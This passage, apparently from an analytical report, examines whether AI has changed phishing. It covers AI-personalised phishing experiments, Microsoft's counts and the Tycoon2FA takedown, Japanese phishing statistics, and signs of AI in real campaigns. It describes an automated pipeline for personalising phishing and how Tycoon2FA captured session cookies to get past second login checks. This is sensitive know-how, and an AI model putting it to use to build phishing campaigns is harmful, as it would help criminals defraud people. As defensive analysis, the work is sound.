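News coverage introduced another error. The headline of PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* continues "than human ones", but in the experiment, emails by human experts did as well as the automated ones. The article relied on The Register, a technology news site, which took the numbers from Microsoft's report. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* also relied on The Register but kept the comparison with "conventional" phishing.

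The comparison isn't among the top ten takeaways of the report's next edition, Microsoft (2026), which covers July 2025 to June 2026. One takeaway is that phishing and similar techniques remain effective "even as AI changes their speed, scale, and personalization", but it doesn't quantify the change. Omitting the comparison from a short list doesn't amount to correcting it, and the April post is still online with its original wording.

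### A test on 7,700 university staff

A much larger experiment separates the effects of AI authorship and personalisation, which the popular comparison combines. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent test emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular phishing training (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, USENIX Security 2026).

The researchers' automated attacker started with only a list of email addresses. For each address, a program ran a web search and downloaded the first five results. One language model picked out the information about the recipient, and a second wrote a profile from it. A third chose a plausible sender, such as a conference organiser, and a further-trained version of that third model wrote the email. The researchers used fairly small open models that ran on a single graphics card because they assumed a careful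 criminal would avoid leaving traces with a commercial AI service.

The researchers compared these emails with three other kinds. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote personalised emails to 100 people, with five minutes for research and two for writing each one. The generic human email was a password-reset notice based on a template from the university's earlier training. The generic AI email invited staff to take a survey about internal communication, and the researchers chose it from three drafts by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

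| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI-written | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

AI authorship alone brought no gain. The generic AI email did slightly worse than the human one, but chance can easily explain the difference. The comparison also involved only one email of each kind, and the two used different pretexts. A survey invitation may tempt fewer people than a password warning, or the staff may have recognised the password warning from earlier training. The result doesn't rule out a modest benefit from AI writing in other campaigns.

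Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, from 3.9% to 10.0%. They divided clicks by the number of emails delivered for the generic emails, but by the number sent for the AI-personalised ones. "Almost tripled" is still a fair description when both rates use the same denominator. Theрate rises from 3.9% to 10.4% using emails delivered, a ratio of 2.6, and from 3.3% to 10.0% using emails sent, a ratio of 3.0.

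A bigger problem is that the two kinds of email went to different people. The program could personalise an email only if it found information about the recipient online, which it did for about half of the staff. Most of the generic emails went to the other half, who may use email differently and some of whose accounts may have been inactive.

Czybik and colleagues anticipated this and sent generic emails to 600 of the people who did have a public profile. In six subgroups of about 100 people each, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked, averaging nearly 6%. Compared with that average, AI personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8 rather than 2.6. The 1.8 is rough because the subgroups are small, but it is the fairer comparison.

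The gain also shrank as the amount of public information grew. Over 12% of people with short or medium-length profiles clicked on the AI-personalised email, compared with only 6.3% of those with the longest profiles. That was hardly more than the 5% to 6% who clicked on a generic email. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased long profiles more freely and departed further from their facts, which made the emails vaguer. An attacker might be able to fix this with a better model or a shorter profile.

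### Why the two experiments disagree about experts

The human expert in the German experiment drew 2.4 times as many clicks per email as the AI. In Heiding and colleagues' experiment, human experts and AI got the same click rate. Chance may explain part of the difference between the two results, since about 100 people received the human expert's emails in the German experiment and only about 24 received the human experts' email in the other.

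The two experiments also differed in their human-written messages and their models. Heiding and colleagues' experts wrote one message for a whole group, while the German researcher wrote to each person individually, using the same kinds of information that the models had. Heiding and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading commercial model in 2024, while Czybik and colleagues used much smaller local models. In a side trial with a few consenting volunteers, Czybik and colleagues found that ChatGPT produced better profiles than their local models. Their 10% is therefore probably below what an attacker with a current commercial model could achieve, and neither experiment shows how today's best models compare with a skilled person.

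The two papers agree on cost. Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 to generate 4,010 personalised emails, or $0.03 each. At a click rate of 10%, that is $0.30 per click. Their human expert needed seven minutes per email, or about 29 minutes per click. At the Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues assume, 29 minutes cost $2.64, nearly nine times as much. So an attacker targeting one particular finance director may still do better to write the email by hand, while one who wants a foothold anywhere in a large organisation can use the model to email everyone.

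In the American experiment, 54% of recipients clicked on personalised AI emails, compared with 10% in the German one. The American recipients were volunteers who expected marketing emails, while the German staff knew that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably made them more careful. The click rate depends heavily on who receives the email, what they expect and how good the model is, so no single percentage can describe "AI phishing" in general.

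We also learn little from either experiment about the other steps between message and loss. The German university exempted the test emails from its spam filter. In a separate check, its security systems flagged only one of 3,949, but those emails had not come from servers with a history of criminal use. The links led to a survey in one experiment and to training material in the other. Nobody could enter a password or pay an invoice, so neither team could measure the success rate s.

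### Shares of different things

Other popular figures give the share of phishing that uses AI, rather than its click rate. KnowBe4, which sells security training and email protection, estimates that about 82% of phishing emails use AI. Kaseya, a business software company, has repeated the figure, as have academic papers and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Because they all repeat KnowBe4's estimate rather than measuring the share independently, the figure is only as reliable as KnowBe4's method.

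Hoxhunt, another company that sells phishing training, reports much lower shares of AI-written messages among emails that got past filters. The two companies count different sets of messages, so filters could in principle explain the gap if they caught AI-written emails far more often than human-written ones.

That difference would have to be very large. Suppose that 820 of 1,000 phishing emails use AI, but that AI accounts for only 5% of those that get through. (The 5% is a stand-in for a low share.) If filters miss 20% of the 180 human-written emails, 36 of them reach an inbox. For AI's share to be 5%, only about two of the 820 AI emails can get through, so filters would have to miss human-written emails more than 80 times as often as AI-written ones. Nothing in the experiments suggests such a difference, and the security systems in Czybik and colleagues' check let almost all of the AI-written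 emails through.

The companies therefore probably differ in what they count as AI or in how well they detect it. "Uses AI" can cover much more than model-written text. It might include a generated logo or small automatic changes to the subject line, which spammers were making with software long before language models.

A broad definition is also easier to meet by accident. Suppose a detector labels an email as AI-assisted if it finds any one of five independent signs of AI. If each sign appears by chance in 10% of emails made without AI, the detector will wrongly label 41% of those emails (1 − 0.9⁵). A share based on a broad definition can't be compared directly with the estimates of at least 51% for spam and 14% for BEC.

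Another common statistic, a 1,265% rise in phishing since the release of ChatGPT, comes from SlashNext, an email-security company. It measures growth in the number of messages and uses ChatGPT's release only as the starting date. The increase means that 1,365 messages arrive for every 100 that did before. If AI had written all the additional messages, it would account for 93% of phishing, but the same rise could have occurred if AI had written none of them.

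## Has the number of attacks grown?

A growth figure like SlashNext's depends on what the analyst counts as one attack. Over three days in February 2026, somebody sent more than 1.2 million emails to people at more than 53,000 organisations. Some posed as a pension update, others as an overdue invoice or a voicemail notice, and each carried a file that led to a fake login page. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape*, a series of quarterly posts about malicious email, counts these emails as one campaign. An analyst could instead count each message, each of the three phishing sites that the files loaded content from, or each report from a recipient.

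Each of these counts can grow while the others stay the same. If the same sender split his next 1.2 million emails into twelve mailings, the number of campaigns would rise but the number of messages wouldn't. Message counts come closest to N, the number of messages attackers send.

### Microsoft's counts for 2026

Microsoft publishes one of the largest message counts. It detected about 8.3 billion email phishing threats in the first quarter of 2026, 7.6 billion in the second and 7.3 billion in the third, a 12% fall overall. The monthly count fell from 2.9 billion in January to 2.4 billion in June. Microsoft reports a 41% rise in September, from an implied 2.1 billion or so in August to nearly 3 billion, roughly the January level.

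These figures show no steady growth in volume during 2026. They are weak evidence about AI's effect since 2022, because the series starts more than three years after ChatGPT's release. If AI had doubled the number of phishing emails in 2023 and the number had then levelled off, the counts for 2026 could look the same. Nine months is also too short a period to separate a trend from seasonal swings.

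Detected emails aren't always blocked. In the third quarter, Microsoft detected about 129 million malicious emails that faked the sender address of a business service such as DocuSign, but many reached inboxes because customers had set up exceptions that overrode the filter. THE Journal's *Phishing Threats Totaled 7.3 Billion in Q3 2026* (2026) reports Microsoft's caution that these findings don't show whether anyone opened the emails or lost an account.

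A few senders can cause a large increase in Microsoft's count of BEC attacks. The count rose roughly 50%, from 10.7 million in the first quarter to about 16 million in the second. But nearly 9 million of the second quarter's attacks came in April, a spike Microsoft attributes to a small number of high-volume campaigns. The count fell to 3.4 million in May and was 3.9 million in June. If April had been like those two months, the second quarter's total would have been about 11 million, almost the same as the first quarter's.

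### The removal of one phishing kit

In March 2026, Microsoft and its partners disrupted Tycoon2FA, a phishing kit that appeared in August 2023. Criminals could rent it from $120 for ten days or $350 for a month. Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026) describes a control panel where customers chose a template and an imitation login page, such as Microsoft 365's, generated an attachment, and viewed the stolen logins as they arrived. The kit also supplied web addresses and hosting.

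The kit appealed to attackers mainly because it could defeat most second login checks. When a victim typed a password into the fake page, the kit immediately passed it to the real service, which asked for a code. The victim entered that too, and the kit captured the session cookie, which a service uses to recognise someone who has already logged in. The attacker could then use the account even after a password change, unless someone also ended the open sessions.

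The kit did not send email, so customers had to arrange that separately. Many used RedVDS, a service that rented out cheap virtual computers. Microsoft had disrupted RedVDS in January.

On 4 March, Microsoft seized 330 of Tycoon2FA's domains under a US court order (Microsoft, *Defending the gates*, 2026). Authorities in six European countries seized other infrastructure. Cloudflare, the internet company that hosted most of the kit's pages, took down the programs that had been sending security researchers to harmless sites such as Amazon (Cloudflare, *Threat brief*, 2026).

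The table compares Microsoft's count of emails linked to the kit with its count of all phishing emails. Figures marked ≈ are calculated from the totals and percentage changes that Microsoft published.

| Month in 2026 | All phishing emails | Linked to Tycoon2FA |
|---|---|---|
| January | 2.9 billion | ≈6.2 million |
| February | ≈2.8 billion | 8.9 million |
| March | 2.6 billion | ≈7.6 million |
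| April | 2.7 billion | ≈5.9 million |
| May | ≈2.5 billion | 1.5 million |
| June | 2.4 billion | 1.2 million |
| July | ≈2.2 billion | 21,000 |

Microsoft reports that email linked to the kit had fallen by 92% by the end of June, compared with an average of 15.1 million a month in the second half of 2025. But the count had already dropped to 8.9 million in February, before the seizures, so about 45% of the decline came before them. Microsoft suggests that the holidays and the loss of RedVDS may have contributed to the earlier drop. Measured from February, the fall by June was still 87%, and by July the kit's email had almost vanished.

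*Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown*, from the competing security company CrowdStrike, came to a different conclusion. CrowdStrike saw activity dip on 4 and 5 March and return to early-2026 levels within days, according to VPN Central's *Tycoon2FA phishing platform rebounds days after major March takedown*. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because early-2026 levels were already only about half the late-2025 average and Microsoft's own count fell by just 15% in March. The steepest fall came in May, late enough that something other than the seizures may have caused it. Microsoft led the operation, so it has an interest in crediting the seizures.

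### What the takedown did to the totals

Microsoft also stated that by mid-2025 Tycoon2FA accounted for about 62% of all the phishing attempts it blocked, including more than 30 million emails in one month. The 62% must describe a much narrower category, because if 30 million emails were 62% of the total, Microsoft would have blocked only about 48 million phishing emails that month, and its counts for 2026 are around fifty times higher. The 62% is therefore not a reason to expect the kit's removal to cut Microsoft's total by more than half.

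In the 2026 series, Tycoon2FA accounted for about 0.3% of phishing emails in February. Between February and June, the kit's monthly volume fell by nearly 8 million emails, while the total monthly volume fell by about 400 million. The takedown directly explains only about 2% of the overall decline. It can't explain September's jump, which added roughly 900 million emails in a month.

Tycoon2FA accounted for a far larger share of the decline in smaller categories. One of them is phishing behind a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated programs, which attackers use to keep security scanners away from a fake login page. Microsoft counted 11.9 million such attacks in March and 2.2 million in June. Tycoon2FA's share of the sites behind CAPTCHAs fell from 41% to 12%. If its share of the emails was similar, the kit accounted for about half of the decline. The same calculation gives about a quarter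 for phishing with QR codes, which fell from 18.7 million attacks to 8.3 million.

A fall of that size could easily hide an increase due to AI. Suppose language models had led other attackers, between March and June, to send a million more CAPTCHA-protected emails a month than they otherwise would have. The category would still have shrunk by 81%, and the count would not reveal the extra million.

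The kit's earlier growth could have misled an analyst in the opposite direction. Tycoon2FA appeared nine months after ChatGPT and became one of the largest phishing services in the world. Its email volume climbed steeply from 2023 to 2025, while attackers were adopting language models. But Microsoft attributes much of the kit's popularity to the disruption of the rival services Caffeine and RaccoonO365, which probably sent their customers looking for a replacement.

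Analysts had unusually good information in this case because they knew the date of the seizures and could recognise the kit's emails by the sites they led to. They have neither advantage with AI, because attackers adopted it gradually and it leaves no reliable mark on a message.

### A count that began before ChatGPT

To see whether growth changed after November 2022, an analyst needs data that starts well before then. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, has published regular counts of phishing sites since the 2000s. Comparing the same quarter of each year removes most seasonal effects.

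| First quarter of | Phishing sites counted by APWG | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 610,000 | |
| 2022 | about 1,030,000 | +68% |
| 2023 | about 1,620,000 | +58% |
| 2024 | about 960,000 | −41% |
| 2025 | about 1,000,000 | +4% |

The count of attacks was already growing by two-thirds a year before ChatGPT's release, when hardly any attacker had a capable language model. It peaked in early 2023, within four months of the release, and then fell while Hao and colleagues' detectors were finding more and more AI-generated text in malicious email.

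This is fairly good evidence that AI did not cause a lasting surge in the number of phishing sites. Attackers may still have sent more messages, since one site can serve a hundred emails or a million. The number of sites might also have fallen further without AI. The count leaves out BEC, since an email asking a clerk to change bank details needs no fake website.

### How a count rises without more attacks

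A security company that gains customers sees more attacks even if each customer receives the same number as before. Cyber Security News' *Threat Actors Attacking Outlook and Google Bypassing Traditional Email Defenses* reports that VIPRE, an email-security company, analysed 1.8 billion emails in the third quarter of 2025 and found 26 million more malicious ones than a year earlier. If 10% of the emails were malicious in both years (an invented rate), VIPRE would have found the extra 26 million by analysing 260 million more emails.

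Dividing the number of threats by the amount of email screened removes most of this effect. Microsoft (2026) reports screening an average of 5.2 billion emails a day, up from 5 billion in its previous yearly report. The second quarter's 7.6 billion threats come to about 84 million a day, or 1.6% of the daily emails screened. If that rate stayed the same, a 4% increase in screened email would raise the number of threats by 4%.

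Changes to detection rules have a similar effect. Suppose attackers send 3 billion phishing emails a month and a filter recognises 80% of them, giving a count of 2.4 billion. If an update raises the share to 88%, the count rises 10% to 2.64 billion, even though attackers sent no more emails. An update can take effect overnight, so it could explain a jump as abrupt as September's, though a few very large campaigns could too. If AI-written emails are harder to recognise, their spread would lower the count even as the problem got worse.

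Microsoft's label also changed, from business email compromise in the earlier posts to "business contact impersonation" in the third-quarter post. The counts form one series only if both labels cover the same emails.

Counts of campaigns and sites also depend on how analysts treat variants. On 1 June 2026, one sender emailed more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. The sender first posed as sales executives who wanted a list of unpaid invoices, then as company heads who wanted their salaries paid into a new account. Microsoft counts this as one campaign because both sets of emails came from the same infrastructure. An analyst who grouped emails by wording would count two. If the sender had used a language model to reword every email, that analyst might have counted thousands.

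Many of Tycoon2FA's web addresses lasted only 24 to 72 hours. A fake login page that stays online for thirty days uses ten addresses if each lasts three days, and thirty if each lasts one. An analyst who measures phishing by counting addresses would record three times as much in the second case, even though the victims saw the same page.

### Whether writing effort limits volume

Microsoft expects AI to let attackers operate "with greater speed, scale, and autonomy". If the time spent writing limited how many messages attackers could send, they should send more when a model saves them that time.

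For bulk phishing, though, writing was already almost free, because an attacker sends the same text to everyone. Two hours of writing for a campaign as large as February's 1.2 million emails would cost about $11 at the Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues used, or about a thousandth of a cent per email. Renting Tycoon2FA for a month cost $350, which already included templates. A model that eliminated the writing would save the attacker about 3% of these two costs combined, and a smaller share if the cost of sending the emails were included.

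The campaign of 1 June shows how much ordinary automation can do. The sender used a short program to insert names and addresses into a fixed text, then sent the emails through Amazon's bulk email service. He wrote to shared mailboxes such as "payroll", so he didn't need to research anyone. He put an invisible image in each email to see who had opened it and was worth pursuing. Microsoft judged that the operation was too large to run by hand, but software could do all of these things many years before ChatGPT.

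Even in BEC, the first email often takes no skill to write. In the second quarter of 2026, 87% to 92% of opening emails were generic lines such as "Are you at your desk?", and only 3% to 8% asked for a particular payment or document. The skilled work begins when somebody replies. If a model handled the replies, one fraudster could keep up many more conversations, and might then send more opening emails to start them. AI seems more likely to increase BEC volume this way than by writing the opening emails faster.

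The Tycoon2FA takedown offers some evidence that infrastructure limited attacks more than access to language models did. Customers could still use any language model after the seizures, but they lost pages to send victims to. The kit's operators moved from Cloudflare to other hosts and registered many new addresses under Russia's .ru domain, yet the volume was still falling by June. Microsoft found that no single service had replaced the kit at a comparable scale.

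This evidence is strong for Tycoon2FA but much weaker for phishing as a whole. Some customers may have moved to several smaller kits, and their 8 million emails a month would be too few to notice in a total of 2.4 billion. Replacements are on sale. Microsoft's *The hidden network* (2026) describes a Chinese-language marketplace for phishing tools and infrastructure, which Microsoft and its partners disrupted that October.

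Email filters also limit phishing, and AI could raise or lower the number of emails sent by helping more of them get through. If using AI to reword each copy gets more emails delivered, phishing becomes more profitable and could attract new senders. But if the delivered share doubles, an attacker can also reach the same number of people with half as many emails. The number of emails sent could therefore fall even if attackers are using AI successfully.

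Tailored phishing emails take a lot of research and writing, so the savings that Heiding and colleagues measured could lead attackers to send far more of them. But suppose attackers sent 100,000 tailored emails a month before AI and now send a million. That increase would add less than 0.04% to a monthly total of 2.5 billion, far too little to notice in Microsoft's counts.

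## How AI has changed the messages

Phishing messages can become more dangerous without becoming more common. Records of real attacks can show changes in five features: language errors, fluency in the victim's own language, personal details, differences between copies, and the realism of the linked page. Fewer errors, more natural phrasing and personal details could raise the success rate s by persuading more recipients. A more realistic page could also raise s by getting more of the people who click to enter a password. Differences between copies mainly help messages get past filters, which would raise the delivered share d.

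The number of language errors in phishing emails is, on its own, a poor guide to AI's effect. Hao and colleagues found fewer errors in emails they had classed as AI-written, but that result is partly circular, and any fluent writer can produce clean English. Fluency in a language that few fraudsters know is a better test. If language models have removed the language barrier, attacks should have grown fastest against the people it protected, such as speakers of Japanese, Korean, Arabic or the Nordic languages.

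### Phishing in Japanese

Japan seems to fit this prediction. It was the target of 4.3% of the new email attacks that Proofpoint, an email-security company, saw worldwide in 2023, 21.0% in 2024 and 83.3% in the first ten months of 2025. These figures come from *「敵」を知る 生成AIにより崩壊した言語壁と日本を狙う詐欺メールの急増* (増田, 2025), slides that Proofpoint's Yukimi Sota (増田) prepared for a Japanese ministry. Sota credits AI with removing the language barrier. Ryan Kalember, Proofpoint's chief strategy officer, makes a similar argument in The Record's *Japan orgs targeted by CoGUI phishing kit impersonating Amazon, Rakuten*, saying that Japanese phishing was rare for years because attackers couldn't speak the language or match the culture.

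Japanese records show a different history. The Council of Anti-Phishing Japan collects reports of phishing. The yearly totals below come from *フィッシング詐欺の現状と対策* (加藤, 2026), a talk by Kato, who chairs the council's steering committee.

| Year | Phishing reports in Japan | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 55,787 | |
| 2020 | 224,676 | +303% |
| 2021 | 526,504 | +134% |
| 2022 | 968,832 | +84% |
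| 2023 | 1,196,390 | +23% |
| 2024 | 1,718,036 | +44% |
| 2025 | 2,454,297 | +43% |

Phishing reports in Japan grew 17-fold between 2019 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT, and 2.5-fold over the next three years. The later growth was larger in absolute terms and sped up again in 2024, so AI may have contributed to it. But the language barrier clearly wasn't keeping phishing out of Japan even before attackers had capable language models.

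*フィッシングの現状と対策の最新動向（2025年版）* (平塚, 2025) gives several other reasons for the rise. Hiratsuka (平塚) works at JPCERT/CC, the Japanese computer emergency centre that handles the council's reports. Attackers began mass mailings to Japan around 2018. During the pandemic, criminals moved from card skimming and face-to-face fraud to phishing, and more people shopped online. Japan also had weaker spam filtering than Western countries, and many companies hadn't adopted the technical checks that expose a forged sender address. Most reports are suspicious messages forwarded by the public, so the totals also depend on how many messages people forward.

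Much of the surge in 2025 came from users of one phishing kit, CoGUI. Proofpoint's *CoGUI Phish Kit Targets Japan with Millions of Messages* reports that the kit has been in use since at least October 2024, probably by Chinese-speaking criminals, and accounted for more than 172 million messages in January 2025. According to The Star's *Over 80 per cent of scam emails globally targeted Japan in May* (2025), the volume plunged over the Lunar New Year holiday, which suggests that the senders had taken time off.

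In October 2025, 80.7% of the messages in Sota's data targeted Japan, but only 136 of the 712 campaigns did. The average campaign against Japan was therefore about 18 times as large as the average campaign elsewhere. A few big operations could produce this pattern without any increase in the number of attackers who can write Japanese.

These operations needed very little original Japanese. Most CoGUI campaigns impersonated Amazon, and an attacker can copy the text of a real Amazon notice. Kato shows mass mailings that reused the same text and changed only the brand. One good translation would be enough for millions of emails, and a criminal could have paid for one in 2019.

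Kalember's own example is a different kind of message, in which a supplier asks a Japanese school district to change its billing details. The attacker has to write original text with the right degree of politeness and answer any reply. A language model could help a foreign fraudster a great deal with this. Sota names Japan as the country where BEC grew most, which supports the language argument better than the overall totals do. But BEC makes up too little of the total volume to explain the 83%.

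The fall in reports in 2026 is further evidence that language wasn't the main limit on volume, since language models hadn't become any worse at Japanese. Reports fell sharply in February, and Kato credits the disabling of malicious proxies and botnets, networks of hijacked devices that relay attackers' traffic. Email from China that had probably passed through them fell from 69.7% of the total to 5.2%. In June the council received 72,370 reports, according to emailexpert (2026), about a third of the monthly average for 2025.

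### Other languages

Language models can also write Korean, Arabic and Finnish, so attacks on speakers of those languages should have risen too, but Proofpoint's figures show no clear rise outside Japan. The Star gives a worldwide total of 100 to 200 million malicious emails a month before 2025. Japan's share in 2024 was 21%, so roughly 80 to 160 million a month went elsewhere. In May 2025, the total reached a record 770 million, but 81.4% of the emails that Proofpoint could analyse targeted Japanese speakers. If the same share applied to the rest, about 140 million went elsewhere, which is within the 2024 range.

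This comparison would miss growth in phishing in a language with few speakers. If phishing in Danish rose from 100,000 emails a month to a million, the worldwide total would hardly change. To detect such a rise, researchers would need a separate count for each language, starting before 2022, and would have to distinguish copied brand notices from original text.

The evidence for Arabic is much weaker. In Khaleej Times (2025), a Proofpoint executive reports that the share of organisations in the United Arab Emirates targeted by BEC rose from 66% to 85% in a year, and suggests that AI could be one reason. But the figures cover BEC in any language, and many businesses in the Emirates work in English, so the rise may have little to do with Arabic.

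Proofpoint's *Human Factor 2025* (2025) notes that most of the email fraud the company tracks is still in English. It also describes a scammer who emails people in France to say that the bank account for their rent has changed. Proofpoint thinks AI may have helped write these emails because some of the phrasing is unusual. But awkward French was once a sign of a foreign fraudster writing without help. If analysts treat both flawless and clumsy prose as signs of AI, they will see evidence of it in almost any email.

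### Personal details and differences between copies

In the German university experiment, AI personalisation multiplied the click rate by about 1.8. If most real phishing became personalised, s could rise substantially. In BEC, however, about nine in ten opening emails were still generic in mid-2026.

Most field evidence on personal detail comes from individual cases. The security company Trend Micro (2026) reports that mass spear phishing mailings in 2025 showed evidence of AI misuse. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes banned accounts whose operators, apparently working for Chinese intelligence, wrote phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese. They asked ChatGPT to adjust the tone, use regional terms and mention particular institutions. They also explored using another company's model to find targets and write to each one automatically, but OpenAI couldn't confirm that they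 did.

APWG counts phishing email campaigns by their distinct subject lines, which gives a rough measure of how much the emails vary. It recorded 81,710 campaigns in the third quarter of 2025 and 45,355 in the fourth. If attackers had increasingly used AI to give each email a new subject, the count should have risen. But one quarter's drop can't establish a trend, and attackers could reword the body of an email without changing its subject.

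Attackers can also vary their messages without AI. Hiratsuka found that almost no two phishing links reported in Japan were identical, because senders attached random strings to the addresses. A short script can do that, so variation in links is not evidence of AI.

### Pages built with AI tools

AI can add little realism to phishing pages that are already close copies of real ones. CoGUI supplies imitations of well-known brands' login pages. The *February 2026 Phishing Email Trends Report* (2026) from AhnLab, a South Korean security company, describes attachments that reproduce the layout, logos and fonts of real pages. A phishing page can therefore look perfect even if its maker has never used a language model.

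The first pages from AI site builders looked worse than these copies. In May 2025, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found two real examples, one offering a free coupon and the other gift cards. Both led to sites that stole passwords. The team judged such attacks "relatively rudimentary" and unlikely to deceive most people. In its own test, a builder turned one sentence about Palo Alto Networks into a plausible company website within seconds, but the site lacked the real brand's design and would have been a poor imitation.

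Site builders made up 40.4% of the AI services that Unit 42 saw attackers misuse for phishing, and writing assistants made up 29.6%. These are shares of services, so they don't measure what fraction of phishing pages AI built. Attackers mainly used the writing assistants as web hosts. The pages hosted there were simple notices such as "You have new documents", with no clear sign of AI, so the 29.6% isn't evidence that AI wrote anything.

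A year later, the pages looked better. Jalal, Ravichandhiran and Dalela (2026), in *What AI Can't Hide When It Writes a Phishing Email*, an analysis for KnowBe4, describe a copy of Microsoft's login page that they couldn't tell from the original. It was hosted on Base44, a service that builds websites from written instructions. They conclude that the attacker made it with a text prompt and a free account, but the hosting alone doesn't prove that, because the attacker could have supplied a copied design. The page's address may have helped more than its appearance, because filters tend to trust established platforms. Hosting a page on one can raise d even if the page is no more convincing than one from a kit.

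### Campaigns with traces of AI

The clearest sign of AI use in the KnowBe4 analysis is an extortion email containing the line "Here is the message formatted and divided into sections:". A chatbot evidently wrote this line to introduce its answer, and the sender forgot to delete it. The line is almost conclusive evidence that a model handled the text, but the word "formatted" means the model could have either written the threat or only arranged what the attacker had already written.

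The other traces are weaker. Jalal and colleagues found long comments, some in Chinese, in the code of a fake Google billing page. The comments explained what each part of the code did and where it sent the stolen data. A criminal has little reason to explain his own code, so a model may well have written them, but human programmers write comments too. The same page was full of emojis, which are very weak evidence of AI use.

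One link in another email carried 19 style settings, including some that make sense only for printed pages. Jalal and colleagues interpret these as unnecessary detail added by a model. But Chrome adds several of the same settings when someone copies formatted text from a web page, so the attacker may instead have pasted the link.

A fake Walmart reward email contained an invented conversation about a food order, hidden from the reader and probably meant to mislead filters. Jalal and colleagues list its evenly spaced timestamps as a sign of AI, but the times they give (5:08, 5:14, 5:21 and 5:29) are six, seven and eight minutes apart. The speakers also kept using the recipient's full email address. That is strange in a conversation, but ordinary mailing software does the same when it fills in a template.

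KnowBe4 also claims that 86% of the phishing attacks it observed over six months involved "some level of AI assistance". These examples show only that AI played a part in some campaigns, so they can't support that percentage. The analysis also doesn't specify how many signs of AI use an email needed to be counted as AI-assisted.

In Microsoft's *AI vs AI detecting an AI obfuscated phishing campaign* (2025), the trace was in an attachment. In August 2025, somebody used a small company's hacked email account to send what looked like a shared PDF. The file contained code that disguised its purpose with business vocabulary. Microsoft's analysts suspected AI and asked the company's own AI tool, Security Copilot, whether a model had written the code. The tool considered this highly likely and gave five reasons:

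- long descriptive names with random endings
- an over-engineered structure
- generic comments in formal language
- a formulaic method of disguise
- technically correct elements that the attack didn't need

Microsoft words its conclusion as "likely", and the evidence doesn't support much more confidence than that. Software for disguising code also produces random names and formulaic structures. The analysts published no error rate for the tool on similar code written by people, and they had no confession or chat log to check its result against.

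A model may have written the code, but Microsoft still blocked the campaign using signals that AI hadn't affected, such as the odd file type, matching sender and recipient addresses, and a web domain already linked to phishing.

Careless attackers are also more likely to leave traces than careful ones. Suppose 500 careless and 500 careful attackers use AI, and 10% of the careless ones leave a trace but only 0.2% of the careful ones do. Researchers would find 50 careless attackers and one careful one. They would greatly underestimate how many attackers use AI, and the campaigns they studied would make AI-assisted phishing look clumsier than it is. If attackers learn to delete chatbot introductions, the number of traces will fall even while AI use grows.

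The operators of the accounts that OpenAI banned repeatedly refined the wording of their emails but left implausible contact details in the signatures.

### When better prose doesn't pay

Some fraudsters may prefer an unconvincing message. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) treats people who reply but never pay as false positives, which take effort to deal with and earn the scammer nothing. An absurd story about West African riches drives away nearly everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer spends his time on people who are likely to send money. In a passage quoted in Bitdefender's *The more ridiculous the Nigerian scam*, Herley argues that a more believable story would attract more replies and more potential victims but earn less profit.

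Suppose a scammer sends a million absurd emails (the figures here are invented). He gets 100 replies, and 20 of those people pay him $2,000 each. If handling each reply costs him $50, his profit is $40,000 − $5,000 = $35,000. A polished version gets 2,000 replies and 30 payments. He takes in $60,000 but spends $100,000 handling replies, so he loses $40,000.

Herley's argument is a model, and there is little evidence that real scammers reason this way. One objection, in a commentary at Cognition and Culture, is that he has no data on which emails succeed. Inexperienced scammers may send most of the "Nigerian" emails because the format is familiar and easy to produce, while a few better-written frauds make more money. Proofpoint's count of advance-fee fraud, in which the victim pays a small sum in the hope of a large one, rose 47% in the year to February 2025. The count doesn't separate absurd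 stories from plausible ones, so it doesn't settle the question.

The argument also applies only when replies take a lot of work to handle. A fake login page collects passwords automatically, so an extra visitor adds almost no work and the attacker has no reason to put people off. In BEC, the attacker needs to convince a particular clerk, who may not be gullible at all.

AI could make polished emails more profitable than absurd ones in advance-fee fraud by making conversations cheaper. If a model handled the replies in the example for $1 each, the absurd email would earn $39,900 and the polished one $58,000. The polished email earns more once a reply costs less than about $10.50. A scammer could therefore lose money by using AI only to improve his first email, but he could profit from using it for both the email and the replies.

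## Whether more attacks succeed: evidence from breach data

If better-written emails had made phishing much more successful against organisations, breach datasets should show the change. Verizon looked for such a change in its 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* and didn't find one.

### How Verizon builds its dataset

Almost a hundred contributors send Verizon records of security incidents. The contributors include law enforcement agencies, cyber insurers and companies that investigate intrusions for the victims. Verizon adds its own investigations and incidents that have become public.

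Contributors describe attacks in different ways, so Verizon converts every record to a common coding scheme called VERIS. The codes cover who attacked, what they did, what they targeted and how the target was harmed. Suppose an employee types a password into a fake login page and an intruder uses it to copy customer files from a server. Verizon would code this as an outside attacker, two actions (phishing and the use of stolen credentials), two targets (the employee and the server) and a loss of confidentiality.

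A breach can involve many actions, but Verizon gives it only one initial access vector, the way the intruder first got in, based on the earliest action the evidence reveals. A breach in which an intruder phished a password and then logged in with it would count as phishing, or as credential abuse if investigators found only the login. Verizon acknowledged in its 2025 edition that some of the passwords in the credential abuse category may have come from unnoticed phishing.

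Verizon excludes attacks on individuals unless an organisation was also harmed. Its ranking of initial access vectors also omits accidents, insider misuse and breaches whose starting point is unknown, which leaves 19,905 of the more than 22,000 breaches in the 2026 edition.

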